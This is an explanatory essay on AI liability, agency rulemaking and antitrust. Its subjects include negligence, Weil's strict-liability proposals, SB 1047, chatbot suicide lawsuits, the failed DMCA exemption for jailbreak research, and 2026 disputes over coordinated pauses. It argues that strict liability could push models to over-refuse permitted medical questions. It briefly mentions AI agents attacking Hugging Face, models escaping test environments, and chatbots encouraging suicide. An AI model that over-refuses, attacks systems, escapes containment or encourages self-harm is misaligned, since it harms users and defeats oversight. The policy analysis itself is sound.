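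In the United States, state courts have made most tort law case by case, and it applies to new technologies without a new statute. But the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

### What an injured person has to prove

Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into databases. If the novice uses these skills to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies, the patient's family must prove duty, breach, causation and damage to win a negligence case against the developer.

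Duty means the developer had a legal obligation to be careful about this kind of harm. California law favours the family at the start, because it makes people responsible for injuries that result from a lack of "ordinary care or skill". But a judge can rule that no duty exists in a whole category of cases, often because liability would burden ordinary and useful activities. Car dealers, for example, don't have to check whether their customers have driving licences, even though some predictably won't. A judge might see programming lessons the same way, which would end the case before it reached a jury.

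The duty is much narrower when the loss is only financial or emotional. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a careless developer whose AI sales agent malfunctions and defrauds a customer. Under existing negligence law, the customer could not recover the money from the developer. He thinks courts should change this.

Breach means that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Learned Hand, who also wrote the tugboat decision, proposed a test in 1947. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

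B < P × L

Suppose a monitoring system would remove a 1% chance of $500 million in harm. The expected harm is $5 million, so a developer should buy the system if it costs $1 million but not if it costs $20 million. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but it shows why a terrible outcome does not by itself prove carelessness. Any precaution that would have stopped the novice would probably have spoiled the lessons for everyone else. A developer that had ignored reports of users planning attacks on hospitals would have a much weaker defence.

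To prove causation, the family must first show that the patient would probably have lived if the developer had taken the missing precaution. They may fail if the novice could have learned the same skills from a free course or another company's model. The carelessness must also be closely enough connected to the harm to count as its proximate cause, the issue in *Palsgraf*. Courts usually ask whether this general kind of harm was foreseeable, even if its details were not.

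The patient's death satisfies the last element, damage. If the attack had hurt nobody, there would be no negligence claim, however careless the developer had been.

A user's crime can help the developer argue that it owed no duty or did not legally cause the harm, but it is not an automatic defence. A hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room cannot escape liability for a theft by blaming the stranger, because the risk of theft is what made handing over the key careless.

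Andrew Ng argued in June 2024 that only applications built for particular customers should create liability, not the underlying models. He was saying what the law should be, and his view would be wrong as a description of current law. Ramakrishnan calls the view that developers should never be liable for misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible".

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047* (2024), discussed a harder hypothetical case with his readers. A company's tests show that its model could help almost anyone start a pandemic. The company trains the model to refuse such requests and publishes the weights. A second person removes the refusals and publishes the modified model, and a third uses it to kill ten million people. Aaronson thought the company and the second person were guilty of "something like reckless endangerment".

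That term comes from criminal law, and he had asked about liability, but his intuition fits negligence quite well. The company knew what the model could do, it should have known that people could easily remove the safeguards, and it could have kept the weights private. Its best defence might be that an equally dangerous model was already available, so withholding this one would not have protected anyone.

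Ramakrishnan also describes a company that gives a university a copy of its model to retrain for diagnosing rare diseases. He doubts that any court would hold the company liable if the university did this carelessly and a patient got the wrong diagnosis, unless the company had some reason to expect carelessness. The company in Aaronson's example had such a reason, because its own tests had revealed the danger.

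### Strict liability and defective products

Strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities. The injured person has to prove causation and damage, but not carelessness. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of someone who sets off dynamite near other people, and compares this to a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand. Both would have to pay even if they had been careful.

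Courts have generally refused to extend this rule from people who use dangerous things to those who sell them. They also consider whether an activity is common. Ramakrishnan expects several companies to have models with dangerous capabilities soon, which would make it harder to argue that developing them is abnormal.

Product liability is a separate set of rules for defective products. A manufacturing defect makes one item differ from its design, as when a bottle leaves the factory cracked. The maker is liable for it however careful it was. A chatbot that encourages suicide probably has a design defect, since every copy has the same flaw. Many courts ask whether a safer design would have been reasonable, which is close to a negligence test. Others apply a stricter test, which is whether the product was as safe as consumers would expect.

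An AI model may not be a product. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. One of Aaronson's readers raised a similar problem without using legal terms. The reader thought that if a typo in *Numerical Recipes*, a well-known book of algorithms, caused an infrastructure failure, its authors should not be liable, and asked why an AI company should be liable for similar mistakes.

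A federal appeals court considered a similar question in 1991. Two people had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product. But it noted that other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, and suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. A chatbot explaining an algorithm resembles the book, while an AI agent that controls a water pump looks more like the charts.

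Product liability also depends on somebody selling or distributing the product. It would therefore not cover many of the ways a model could cause harm, such as a company's internal use, theft of the weights and many open releases.

Neither form of strict liability makes a developer liable for everything users do. A rule that did would cover programming lessons and an email tool that happened to help somebody send malware. Ramakrishnan expects virtually all courts to reject such a rule.

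### What SB 1047 would have added

Aaronson wrote that under SB 1047 a company could be sued if it failed to take reasonable precautions and its AI then caused a catastrophe, "which was presumably already true, but the bill makes it extra clear". This is correct if he meant that injured people could already sue. Dean Ball, one of the bill's critics, similarly argues in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that tort liability applies unless a law removes it, and that no law shields software from it. SB 1047 expressly left existing rights and remedies in place.

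But Aaronson did not say who could sue. A negligence case needs an injured person with the time and money to bring it. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General act for the public, in some cases before any harm occurred. The state could also have collected a penalty without proving what each victim had lost. That could matter after a cyberattack that cost millions of people $50 each, because few of them would find it worth hiring a lawyer.

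The bill would also have made it harder to argue that developers owed no duty. A judge in an ordinary negligence case might rule that a developer need not guard against criminal users, but SB 1047 would have required reasonable care against certain catastrophic risks, including risks from misuse. California courts also presume negligence when someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of injury it was meant to prevent, to the kind of person it was meant to protect. Victims suing a developer might have invoked this presumption by showing a violation of SB 1047, though developers would surely have contested that use of the law.

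SB 1047 might have changed liability cases most by making more evidence available. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that many AI companies disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for outsiders to establish liability when something goes wrong. The bill would have required written safety plans, audits and incident reports. Under its final text, courts would also have had to consider how good a developer's plan was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with similar companies' plans.

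Another of Aaronson's readers warned that this comparison would lead companies to copy one another's plans, because doing what everyone else did would be the best defence in court. If the shared plan missed something, every company would fail in the same way and probably escape liability. The incentive to copy is real, but the reader overstated the strength of the defence. As in the tugboat case, what other companies did would have been relevant but not decisive.

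Other provisions of the March 2024 version would have changed ordinary liability. A new state agency would have drafted model jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a dangerous AI model. The state could have collected the whole of a shared penalty from any one of the companies responsible. Courts could also have looked past a corporate structure designed to avoid liability, such as one that put a developer's riskiest model in a subsidiary with almost no money.

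Aaronson therefore described the position of victims fairly well but left out most of what the statute would have done. He also did not mention that liability can discourage companies from looking for danger. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer may avoid investigating or disclosing a risk because its findings could help a plaintiff prove that the harm was foreseeable. A law that requires testing and record-keeping makes such avoidance harder, which is one reason he wants regulation as well as liability.

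### Weil's case for making companies pay for risk

AI safety researchers learned much of what they know about this subject from Gabriel Weil. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), an April 2024 episode of the podcast AXRP, the host told him that most listeners had no legal background and might have trouble with the term "tort law". Weil's paper was about using tort law to make AI companies pay for the risks they impose on other people. A company that profits from a powerful model while others bear the danger has too little reason to be careful.

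Weil's forum post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, which summarizes the paper, identifies two problems with current law: injured people must prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim to punish the defendant. Weil was "highly confident" in his account of existing law and said other legal scholars disputed only minor points of it, but he acknowledged that his proposed changes were much more controversial.

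In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposed that courts or legislatures treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable. He also proposed compulsory insurance and a new use of punitive damages. He repeated all three proposals in a Harvard Law School talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), where he said the required insurance would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. California's SB 1047 did not go nearly as far. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), Weil praised the bill as a first step but said that it fell short and that frontier developers should be strictly liable.

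Weil accepts that classifying software development as abnormally dangerous would significantly extend existing law, but he thinks the extension fits the reasons for having the category. A legislature could enact the extension, so the more important disagreement is about whether it would be a good rule.

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it makes developers pay for all the harm they cause even though they receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a model can tell people the safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most users ask for good reasons, but a few will use the answer to hurt themselves. If the developer must pay whenever that happens, it may train the model to refuse far too often. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unjustified.

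Weil replies that governments should subsidise beneficial kinds of AI development. But Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy would not solve this problem. The company would receive the money whether or not its model answered the question about medicine, so it would still save money by refusing. A subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, and it is hard to imagine a legislature designing one.

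A narrower rule could apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the boundary clearly. A model that attacks a power grid by itself seems to qualify, but it is less clear whether a model that finds flaws in complicated code would, or one that finds them only in simple code. This difficulty is real, but drafters could probably agree on a few extreme cases. The objection about lost benefits is also weaker for pathogen design than for medical advice.

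Some of Weil's critics accept a role for liability. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (May 2024) gave it a supporting role until proper regulation existed. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should be central because it directly addressed the basic problem, the risk that companies impose on others. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, later argued that it was too early to rely on tort law because the norms of AI were still forming. Weil (2025) disagreed in *The Case for AI Liability*.

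### When the harm is larger than the company

Whatever the standard of care, a company cannot pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a model with a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the company would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion, so it expects to pay only 0.1% of that, or $50 million.

Now suppose a $200 million precaution would remove the risk. The precaution would be well worth the money for society, and under Hand's formula the company would be negligent not to take it. But the company would spend $200 million to save $50 million. Liability alone does not give its executives enough financial reason to prevent a catastrophe, though they may want to do so for other reasons.

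Strict liability may work less well than negligence when a disaster would cause more damage than the developer could pay for. Ramakrishnan compares a release that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage with a more profitable one that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so under strict liability it might as well choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release could persuade a jury that the developer had been careful, in which case the developer might owe nothing.

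In his more detailed example, a developer has $5 billion in assets and a possible disaster would cost $200 billion. The last two columns of the table are calculated from his figures, assuming each cost is the total for that safety programme.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus the developer's expected payment under strict liability | Cost plus expected harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
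| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic programme, which costs it least. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced programme if courts accepted that programme as reasonable care, because it could then spend $50 million and owe nothing after a disaster. This result supports Ramakrishnan's argument.

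He also says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but on these figures the incentive would be too small. The comprehensive programme would cost $200 million even if it removed all liability, while the basic programme and its expected payment would together cost $60 million. A court using Hand's formula would require the comprehensive programme, because an extra $150 million avoids $800 million in expected harm, but the developer would do better to adopt the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. Negligence therefore has the advantage here only if courts require less care than they should.

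Compulsory insurance would give victims more money to claim and make the developer pay for more of the risk in advance. In the example of the $50 billion company, the $200 million precaution would pay for itself if the company carried at least $150 billion of insurance. The insurance and the company's own assets would then total $200 billion, and 0.1% of that is $200 million. This assumes that the insurer charges exactly the expected cost and reduces the premium once the company takes the precaution. If the insurer could not tell good safety work from bad, it would charge careful and careless developers the same, and the premium would give them no incentive to take precautions.

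That much insurance would be difficult to find. American nuclear plants must carry insurance and, after a serious accident, pay into a shared fund, but the two together provide only about $16 billion.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group whose board included Weil, wrote model legislation and considered making frontier developers buy insurance. It never found a satisfactory answer to how much insurance to require. It also left open how much of a loss the developer could bear itself, which harms a policy must cover and which it could exclude. A policy that excluded pandemics and cyberattacks, for example, might satisfy a badly drafted requirement without covering the disasters the drafters had in mind. The group also had not worked out what reinsurance to require, meaning the cover that insurers buy so that one enormous claim does not bankrupt them.

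Strict liability created a different drafting problem, because tort law varies from state to state. The Center for AI Policy's staff thought the proposal needed suitable statutory language for all fifty states, and lawsuits that would give judges a chance to adopt the rule themselves. A researcher who supports the principle of "strict liability for AI" therefore still has most of the legal work to do.

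Weil tries to avoid the bankruptcy problem by using punitive damages to charge the company for catastrophic risk after a smaller accident, while it can still pay. Suppose the flaw that creates the 0.1% chance of catastrophe also creates a 10% chance of an accident costing $100 million. Ordinary compensation for the smaller accident raises the company's expected payments by $10 million, to $60 million. Punitive damages of $1.4 billion after that accident would add another $140 million, so the $200 million precaution would pay for itself.

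Courts could not easily award that much. The US Supreme Court has said that the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation, and this award would be 14 times. An award of nine times the compensation would be $900 million, and the company's expected payments would reach only $150 million. State laws also usually require malice or something similar for punitive damages. A legislature could remove that requirement more easily than it could avoid the constitutional limit.

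In a forum discussion, Weil conceded another weakness, which is that companies might eliminate the small accidents that trigger punitive damages without doing much about the catastrophic risk. In the example, a $20 million patch might prevent the $100 million accident and leave the chance of catastrophe unchanged. The company would buy the patch, and the public would lose a useful warning. He would therefore allow these damages only if the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller harm would also tend to reduce the larger risk. A jury would need good technical evidence to judge that.

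### New cases and laws since 2025

The first large group of American lawsuits about chatbots has mostly concerned suicides and other harm to individual users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her teenage son killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue, including product liability claims about the app's design. The judge found the mother's allegations sufficient at that stage but did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle that case and four related ones in January 2026, so no appeals court will decide in those cases whether a chatbot is a product.

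Families have also sued OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, another teenager who killed himself, allege that the company cut months of planned safety testing to one week so that it could launch GPT-4o a day before a Google release. No court had accepted this as fact when Ramakrishnan discussed the complaint, but the allegation shows the kind of evidence a family may need to prove breach. To make breach easier to prove, he suggests letting a jury infer negligence from a model's behaviour when that behaviour is outrageous, such as encouraging a child's suicide. A jury can already make a similar inference when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by.

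Legislatures have begun to change the rules too. California's AB 316 (2025) stops defendants from arguing that they are not liable because an AI system acted autonomously, though an injured person still has to prove the rest of their case. California's SB 243 (2025) lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. In Congress, the proposed AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue AI developers for product liability. Michigan and Florida legislators have proposed allowing lawsuits over chatbots that harm minors, with up to $10,000 per violation in the Florida bill. Most of these state measures deal with injuries to individual users, whereas SB 1047 and Weil's proposal were mainly about disasters.

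In October 2024, the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the common law often influence judges, approved a project on liability for AI. Ramakrishnan is among those working on it. The project's principles will not bind courts, but they may help settle questions that legislatures leave open.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped injured people obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and prove that somebody's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National laws still govern most negligence claims in the EU.

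The revised Product Liability Directive remains in place and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Injured people must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. Courts can presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, or when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely.

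Only individuals can claim under the directive. If a defective model helped a hacker shut down a hospital, an injured patient could seek compensation from the developer even though the hacker was also to blame. The hospital could not use the directive to recover its lost income.

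## Agency rules, public comments and antitrust permission

Liability rules mostly apply after someone has suffered harm. An agency can set detailed duties in advance, but only if a legislature has given it the power. AI researchers deal with agencies mainly when they comment on rules an agency is considering or want an agency to confirm that something they plan to do is allowed. In both cases, they can easily overestimate what the agency is able to give them.

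### How an agency makes a binding rule

No US federal agency has a general power to regulate AI. Congress has to delegate that power by statute to a suitable agency (NIST, for example, does not regulate). Congress could pass a law that requires AI developers to report serious incidents and tells the Commerce Department to define "serious incident" by rule.

The department would follow the notice-and-comment procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It would publish a proposed rule, perhaps defining a serious incident as one that causes at least $1 million of damage, and explain its reasons. Anyone could then send comments, usually for a month or two. The department would read the comments, decide whether to change the proposal, and publish a final rule with its responses to the significant comments. The final rule would normally take effect at least 30 days later.

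The department could raise the figure to $5 million if the comments persuaded it. It could not make developers apply for a licence, because the statute covers only reporting. Even with a broader statute, it would need to publish a new proposal, since nobody reading the old one could have known to comment on licences.

A developer that disliked the final rule could sue. The judge would check whether the department had delegated authority to make the rule, followed the required procedure and reasoned sensibly from the evidence, but not whether $5 million was the best possible figure.

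For forty years, under a case called *Chevron*, judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute as long as the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Herring companies had objected to a rule that made them pay for government observers on their boats, when the statute did not clearly require them to pay. Judges must now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, though they may still find the agency's view persuasive.

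Agencies can still make rules after *Loper Bright*. Congress can give an agency discretion, and a judge then checks that the agency stayed within it. In the example, Congress told the department to define "serious incident", so the department could still choose between $1 million and $5 million. If Congress had used the phrase without saying who should define it, a judge would make the final decision on its meaning. People who draft AI bills now have more reason to spell out the delegation.

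A request for information commits an agency to much less than a proposed rule does. The agency asks questions and does not have to answer the replies or act on them. In February 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked the public what should replace their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they had withdrawn in December 2024. The comment period closed in May, and *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, reported that no replacement had followed. Even new guidelines would only describe how the agencies planned to enforce the law.

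A proposed rule doesn't bind anyone, but it starts the procedure that can lead to a binding one. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring developers to report on training runs of more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule, so developers never had to send those reports.

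### What makes a comment count

An agency can adopt a rule that most commenters oppose, if it has the power and gives good reasons. But it must respond to any comment that, if correct, would be a reason to change the rule. A one-sentence reply may be enough for ten thousand copies of a message saying that a rule will kill innovation. If one researcher shows that a benchmark in the proposed rule gives different results each time, the agency must address the problem, or a judge may send the rule back.

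Courts also tend to reject objections that nobody raised during the comment period, so a useful comment is written partly for a judge who may read it two years later. It identifies the provision, supplies the evidence and method, and preferably offers replacement wording. An agency need not answer an open letter unless somebody submits it as a comment, even though the letter may get more attention from journalists.

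### The powers of the Frontier Model Division

California's SB 1047 shows how hard it can be to see what a bill delegates. Its March 2024 text would have created a Frontier Model Division within the state's technology department. The Division would have reviewed developers' annual certificates, advised the Attorney General about possible violations, and accredited outside bodies to check compliance. It would also have held confidential meetings where developers could share safety practices, as long as the meetings complied with antitrust law.

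The Division would also have issued "guidance, standards, and best practices". Under the bill, this guidance would have been close to a rule, because a developer that could not rule out hazardous capabilities would have had to implement all "covered guidance", which included whatever the Division issued.

Besides guidance from the state, covered guidance included the safety practices of companies with comparable models, and standards "commonly or generally recognized by relevant experts in academia or the nonprofit sector". If AI safety researchers had settled on a new test, they might have changed what companies legally had to do, without an agency proposing anything or the public commenting. If the experts had disagreed, a developer would have had trouble knowing whom to follow.

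Critics who feared open-ended authority had a good case against this version. By the summer, the clearest example of delegation was the power to update the compute thresholds. Ng's complaint about that power was a policy objection rather than a legal one, since legislatures routinely delegate such decisions to unelected officials. The US Supreme Court has upheld a statute that told an agency to set air-quality limits "requisite to protect the public health", which is at least as vague as the Division's instruction to prevent "unreasonable risks".

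In August, Wiener removed the Division but kept the Board of Frontier Models, which was to have overseen it, and enlarged the board from five members to nine. The members were to include experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons, as well as people from the AI industry and the open-source community. The state would still have had the powers that had worried Ng and Amodei, because the Government Operations Agency would have written the regulations on thresholds and audits, subject to the board's approval.

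### The copyright exemption for AI research

AI researchers took part in one federal rulemaking from beginning to end. They wanted permission to test AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour without breaking copyright law, but did not get it.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally makes it illegal to get around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film or a program. Every three years, the Register of Copyrights holds a proceeding and recommends exemptions to the Librarian of Congress, who decides whether to grant them. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Exemptions to Prohibition Against Circumvention of Technological Measures* (2024), the test for an exemption is whether the ban hurts, or is likely to hurt, people's ability to use a class of works lawfully.

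The people asking for an exemption had to justify it, whereas in an ordinary rulemaking the agency has to justify the rule it wants. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Register of Copyrights recommends an exemption only when a "preponderance of the evidence" supports it, meaning that the necessary conditions are more likely than not to exist. The researchers therefore had to show that Section 1201 was hindering their work, not only that the work was valuable.

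Jonathan Weiss filed the petition in 2023, asking for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. Supporters included the security company HackerOne and a group of academic AI researchers. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the request expanded to cover "trustworthiness" research, including tests for output that is biased, is sexually explicit or infringes copyright. An older exemption already protected people looking for security flaws, but a chatbot can produce racist answers without having a security flaw.

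The supporters also worried about jailbreaking, which means writing prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. If a safeguard counts as an access control, a researcher who jailbreaks a model might be breaking federal law. Both sides filed written comments, and the Copyright Office held a hearing on the proposal on 17 April 2024 (transcript in *Section 1201 Public Hearing*, 2024). The Register also had to consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, which viewed the proposal more favourably than she did.

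In October 2024, the Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption. She accepted that trustworthy AI was important but found that the researchers' difficulties came from "third-party control of online platforms", not Section 1201. An exemption therefore "would not ameliorate their concerns", according to the final rule, which Levy quotes in *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*. The Librarian adopted all of her recommendations, which included more than two dozen exemptions for other people, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

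For example, suppose a researcher opens an account with a chatbot company and sends thousands of prompts to test whether the model describes job applicants differently by race. The company decides that she has broken its terms of service and closes her account. An exemption from Section 1201 would protect her from a claim that she had circumvented an access control, but it would not restore her account or prevent the company from suing her for breach of contract.

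The exemption would have been more useful if the company sold an encrypted model that ran on the researcher's own computer. To study that model, she might need to break the encryption, which is much closer to what Section 1201 prohibits. But for a model on the company's servers, she mostly needed either a promise from the company not to punish good-faith research or a law that gave researchers access. Perlmutter suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to help.

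The legal obstacle the researchers had named was therefore mostly not the one in their way. It seems harsh to call this a misreading, because NTIA had also considered the question and come to a different view, and nobody could be sure how a court would treat jailbreaking. A researcher without a lawyer might well give up after one threatening letter. The denial also did not settle whether jailbreaking breaks the law, because refusing an exemption does not mean deciding that somebody needs one.

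### What antitrust law forbids competitors to agree

AI laboratories also want to know whether they may cooperate on safety. Felstead argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of antitrust scrutiny may discourage useful joint testing and information sharing. In April 2026, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief told Semafor that his division monitored information sharing between AI companies (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*). People in AI policy sometimes suspect, however, that companies exaggerate their fear of antitrust scrutiny because it gives executives an excuse to avoid safety agreements.

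Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not apply to decisions a company makes on its own, so OpenAI needed nobody's permission to pause some of its training after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The legal question arises if OpenAI and Anthropic agree that both will pause.

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal without asking about their effects: agreements to fix prices, divide up customers, or produce less just to raise prices. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", comparing the harm to competition with the benefits. Courts are more likely to allow a limit on competition if it is a necessary part of a useful joint project. For example, two laboratories that build a shared testing facility can agree on who may see the results.

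Safety is a weaker defence in antitrust law than a computer scientist might expect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers*, decided in 1978, the society had banned competitive bidding because it thought low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court did not allow this defence, because Congress had chosen competition and a profession could not justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. An AI laboratory that said "we agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe" would be making a similar argument.

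Courts have good reason to be suspicious. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed the annual meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. The steel makers said plastic was a fire hazard, but it also competed with their product. The Supreme Court let the plastic company's antitrust case go ahead. Neither case makes safety standards illegal, and engineers write them all the time. Courts are more likely to accept a standard that rests on technical merits and came from a fair process.

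The table applies these principles to things AI laboratories might do. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* makes much the same distinction between sharing information about threats and coordinating the speed of development.

| What the laboratories do | Likely treatment under Section 1 |
|---|---|
| One laboratory pauses by its own decision | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Several share reports of attacks, vulnerabilities and defences | Usually lawful if they leave out prices and product plans |
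| Several use the same safety test | Rule of reason; the main worry is a test that shuts out rivals |
| Several agree not to release a model that fails the test | Rule of reason, probably, with more risk because it affects what reaches the market |
| Several agree not to train larger models for six months | Serious risk, and perhaps illegal whatever its effects |
| All of them obey an act of Congress that requires a pause | Lawful, because Congress imposed the limit |

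The claim that antitrust law forbids safety agreements between laboratories is therefore much too broad. The narrower claim that it may forbid agreements to slow down is reasonable, though the law is unclear. No court has decided how the rules apply to a slowdown meant to prevent a catastrophe.

### Asking the Justice Department in advance

A company that is unsure whether a plan would violate antitrust law can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The company describes the plan and supplies the relevant documents. The department can reply that it does not currently intend to sue, reply that it might, or decline to give a view. The FTC has a similar procedure for advisory opinions.

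A request for antitrust permission has to be specific, because a general question such as "May we cooperate on safety?" would get no useful answer. Three laboratories could instead explain that they plan to warn one another within 24 hours if a model escapes from a test environment, that the warnings will leave out training methods and release dates, and that any other developer may join. Lawyers would write most of the request, but only a technical researcher could say which details a laboratory needs to protect itself.

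In 2000, the Justice Department told a research group for electricity companies that it did not intend to challenge a plan to exchange information about cybersecurity threats. In 2014, the department and the FTC issued a general statement that properly designed sharing of technical information, such as threat signatures and defences, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Sharing a prompt that makes several AI companies' models give instructions for a weapon would fit this precedent quite well, but agreeing on when to release their next models would not.

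The department can change its mind after issuing a favourable letter. Neither a letter nor general guidance stops a state or a customer from suing, although Mondaq notes that judges may find agency guidance persuasive. Only Congress can create a true exemption. People who ask the government for a "waiver" may mean a letter, general guidance or an exemption, which give very different amounts of protection.

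Private lawsuits matter because a successful plaintiff can collect three times the damage. Suppose a court finds that an illegal slowdown cost each of 10 million subscribers $12. The total loss is $120 million, so the companies owe $360 million. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture can limit what they owe to the actual damage. But Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that the act gives only partial protection. An agreement to do less research might not count as a joint research venture.

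### The 2026 calls to slow down

The argument over antitrust became urgent in 2026. Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify, and in June Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one. On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. He wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined the call the same day.

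Amodei's sentence was too pessimistic about conversations between laboratories, which can discuss vulnerabilities and defences without an antitrust waiver if they are careful about what else they discuss. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. But Amodei was also proposing that the whole industry slow down, and companies that agreed with each other to do that would have much more reason to want antitrust protection.

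Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they wanted barriers against new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving a personal opinion. Lina Khan, who had led the FTC under President Biden, also said that existing laws were sufficient. The two rarely agree, which suggests that the objection was not just partisan.

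The Justice Department was more open to discussion. Stanley Woodward, who headed its antitrust work, said on 17 September that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity statement for AI. He promised a meeting to any frontier laboratory that wanted one but said no one had requested one, Perfil reported in *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Amodei had publicly called for a waiver five days earlier, and Woodward's office could say how it would enforce the law. By 7 October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

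Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrower exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to copy their models. As described, it would have made it easier for companies to talk to each other, but would not have covered an agreement to slow down. Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

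By 21 September, a private lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). To win, the plaintiffs would have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down. Public statements by several chief executives that slowing down was a good idea would not be enough, even if each company then slowed down. An email offering to pause if a rival did the same, followed by a reply accepting, would be much stronger evidence. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the slowdown harmed them, for example by denying them a better model for the same monthly price.

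Critics doubted the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez competes with those companies, so he has an interest too. Still, an exemption written by the largest developers could easily protect them from smaller ones, and the steel conduit case shows that this worry is plausible.

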